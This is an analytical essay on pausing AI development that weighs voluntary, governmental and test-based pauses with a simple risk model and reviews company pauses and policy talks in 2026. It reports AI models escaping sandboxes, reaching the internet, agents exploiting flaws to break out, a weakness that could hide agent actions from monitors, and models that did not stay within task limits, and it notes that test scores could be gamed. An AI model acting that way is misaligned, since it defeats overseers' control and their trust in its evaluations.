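The dangers depend on who does the pausing. A voluntary pause by the leading developer needs no new regulator and ends automatically once a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind relatively attractive, but the leader can pause for only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more of the listed dangers. An international ban with good inspections removes the problem of military exemptions, but is the most likely to become permanent, because development would have stopped in every country.

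### Pauses that never end

Critics of long pauses think a pause could well become permanent. One put the chance at 10% to 50% that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, under laws with no predictable expiry date. A government might do this without deciding to. American law permits new nuclear power stations, for example, but regulators tightened the requirements so far that capacity has hardly grown since 1990. The overhang could also make governments more reluctant to end a pause, since it makes resuming more frightening the longer the pause lasts.

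Bostrom suggests a psychological route to the same result. People weigh immediate discomfort far more heavily than later benefits, so those in charge of a launch date could keep postponing it, just as a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep putting it off. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or one international body controlled the timing.

The critics also worry about enforcement. The price of computing power has halved every two to three years since 1945. If governments made chips ten times more expensive, ordinary progress would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Better training methods would also make the forbidden systems cheaper. The critics argue that to maintain a pause for decades, governments would have to monitor laboratories and private computers everywhere, and that the resulting distrust and corruption might outlast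 the monitoring. Defenders of a long pause reply that governments could also ban research on better chips and training methods, which would be easier than policing everyone's computer.

PauseAI, a campaign group, answers many of these objections in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* The group asks for an indefinite pause, so it doesn't expect a lapse to hand the lead to careless companies. On secrecy, it points out that large training runs need enormous amounts of power and special buildings, and that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply of chips. It would include chip improvements in the pause to limit the overhang. It would also let regulators approve some larger training runs so that safety researchers could learn from stronger models.

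The group admits that politicians might agree on a compromise that is worse than no pause, such as a national ban that lets a less careful country get ahead. Its remedy is to be clear and consistent about what it wants. This seems weak, since campaigners don't write the final text of a law.

To prevent a permanent ban, PauseAI would state in advance that development may resume once it is possible to build provably safe AI and there is broad agreement on how to do it. The critics think this condition would itself make the ban permanent. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions, and the critics doubt that anyone could meet such a standard within decades, or perhaps even centuries.

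In the model, the total risk depends heavily on whether proving an AI system safe takes decades or centuries. Suppose that restraint never lapses and that h is 0.2% a year. If the proof takes thirty years on average, the total risk is about 6%, compared with 20% for an immediate launch. If it takes three hundred years on average, the total risk is about 38%. The two options are equally risky if the average is 125 years. A person who expects the proof to take several decades can therefore support PauseAI's condition as a way to lower the total risk, even though most people alive now would not live to see the launch.

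Even a permanent ban would take a long time to become more dangerous than an immediate launch. If the risk of catastrophe under the ban is 0.2% a year, it takes 112 years to add up to the 20% risk of launching now. The ban would eventually be more dangerous, but the cures and wealth that people would lose in the meantime are a stronger argument against it.

### Pauses tied to test results

Developers could stop when a test shows that a system is dangerous, rather than on a set date. Under this proposal, regulators would agree on standard tests, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. A company whose model reached a set score would have to stop making its models more capable until it could show that the harm would not occur.

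Supporters of such conditional pauses expect them to start later than a blanket pause, when researchers have stronger models to study. They also expect them to last longer, because a failed test is better evidence than an argument, and the public would be more willing to wait. A company can accept the rule without giving up any current work. But a blanket pause is easier to explain to voters and harder to evade. Under a conditional pause, a company could train its model to score just under the limit, or the test could miss the danger.

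Another objection is that governments often need several years to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force, so a country that started negotiating only after a model had failed a test would be too late. This is a good reason to negotiate the tests and penalties early, but it doesn't show that the pause itself has to start early.

A test can also control how a pause ends. In the earlier example, restraint had a 3% chance each year of ending in a secure state and a 10% chance of ending in a lapse. If restraint ends in both cases because a system passes its safety tests, then 3 passes in 13 are correct and the other 10 let through a system that is as dangerous as ever. The total risk is still 16.7%. If researchers improve the tests so that 9 passes in 13 are correct, the total risk falls to 7.6%, although restraint lasts just as long. Bostrom thinks a rule that allows launches only after developers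 meet safety standards may in theory be better than a ban, but he doubts that regulators could write the standards precisely enough.

Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) describes a simpler measure that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026. Companies would measure each model's perplexity, a score for how well it predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). OpenAI reports about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. The companies would agree not to go below some score until they could understand and monitor their models to a defined standard. The proposal doesn't specify a first threshold, and no company has signed a binding agreement. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't directly measure the abilities people care about. A company could also make its models more capable while staying within the limit, because better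 reasoning methods can improve a model without changing its score.

### What the company pauses of 2026 changed

AI companies paused work several times in 2026, for days or weeks at a time. In the model, a pause that lasts six weeks on average has a lapse rate of almost nine a year. Even with s at 3%, such a pause lowers a total risk of 20% only to 19.95%. To lower the risk by one percentage point through a secure state alone, the pause would need about a 5% chance of leading to lasting safety within the six weeks. None of the 2026 pauses could plausibly have had a chance that high, so their value depends on whatever the companies kept in place afterwards.

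OpenAI paused training on its most advanced models in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. The company also moved resources to safety work, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause in training for models meant for release lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run restarted on 28 August. About three weeks later, another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The August pause may have improved safety in other ways, but it did not make OpenAI able to contain its own models.

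OpenAI then paused training for eleven days from 20 September and used the time to test its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their environments and found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access barred during training. It told the public on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

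Repairs like these lower the danger that current agents pose while companies train them, which is part of h. They could also make a later pause safer. But the agents still tried to escape when asked to, and OpenAI did not claim to have changed that. No one independent has confirmed all of the repairs either. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified this by 22 October.

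OpenAI also held back a finished product. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. By 26 November, according to the newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2. The decision kept one model from the public and delayed the next release by weeks. It lowered the risk at launch only to the extent that 6.2 stays within its limits better than 6.1 did.

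Anthropic took similar measures in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps followed the break-ins it disclosed in July.

Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident forced it. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long initial stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his reason as "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

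Anthropic made some changes that may outlast the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic also moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Better protection against theft makes it harder for a rival to undermine a future pause by stealing the leader's model. More safety staff may lower the risk at launch, and if the transfers are permanent, they matter more than the six-week delay.

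There are reasons to discount the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself when its work on security and alignment is good enough. It had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, and it released two new models on 9 November. The article still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

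The length of a delay should also be compared with how much AI development has sped up. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double the speed, a year's worth of progress takes six months, so a six-week delay offsets less than a quarter of the time saved.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Unlike a single pause, such a rule would slow every generation of models. But the exemption for safety work could weaken it, because the company itself decides which research counts as safety work.

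### Pledges, proposals and talks between governments

Company pauses are short mainly because of competitors. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that society may need "the option to buy time", that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The letter did not slow AI development, but the tools they requested would directly affect the model's rates, because a pause that governments can verify is less likely to lapse and gives people more time to reach a secure state.

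Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, found no formal agreement to slow down as of 19 August, only plans. The White House wanted to vet advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry-wide body to test them. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Auditors with real access could help implement a later pause, but the accord itself does not delay AI development.

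In September, Amodei called for slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two for safety work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes his 30 November essay as a sequel. The essay turned his call into proposals for legislation, including a law that would block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. This would be a pause tied to test results. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

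Amodei's critics think a year or two is far too little. Amodei believes that, with the right choices, people can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that good engineering and moderate caution may be enough for today's systems but not for much stronger ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects making the risk very small to take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

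In the model, they disagree about how quickly people can find lasting safety. Suppose h is still 0.2%, the risk at launch is still 20%, and restraint lasts a year and a half on average before it lapses. If people need two years on average to find lasting safety (s = 50%), the total risk falls to about 12%. If they need ten years (s = 10%), it falls only to about 18%. Restraint would then have to last ten years on average to bring the risk down to 11%. So Amodei's plan is good if the problem is nearly solved. If Lifland is right that it isn't, an extra year or two achieves little unless people use it to make a longer slowdown possible.

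That would require China's participation. Chinese critics described the American calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, published two days after Amodei's September essay. But on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could make a period of restraint less dangerous, since a government that can ask about an incident is less likely to mistake it for an attack. The dialogue could eventually lead to a joint limit, but in December Lifland was still arguing that one should be negotiated.

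Even without an agreement, the United States might be able to slow down for longer than its lead suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies kept new models private for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, and they don't cover a complete halt of several years.
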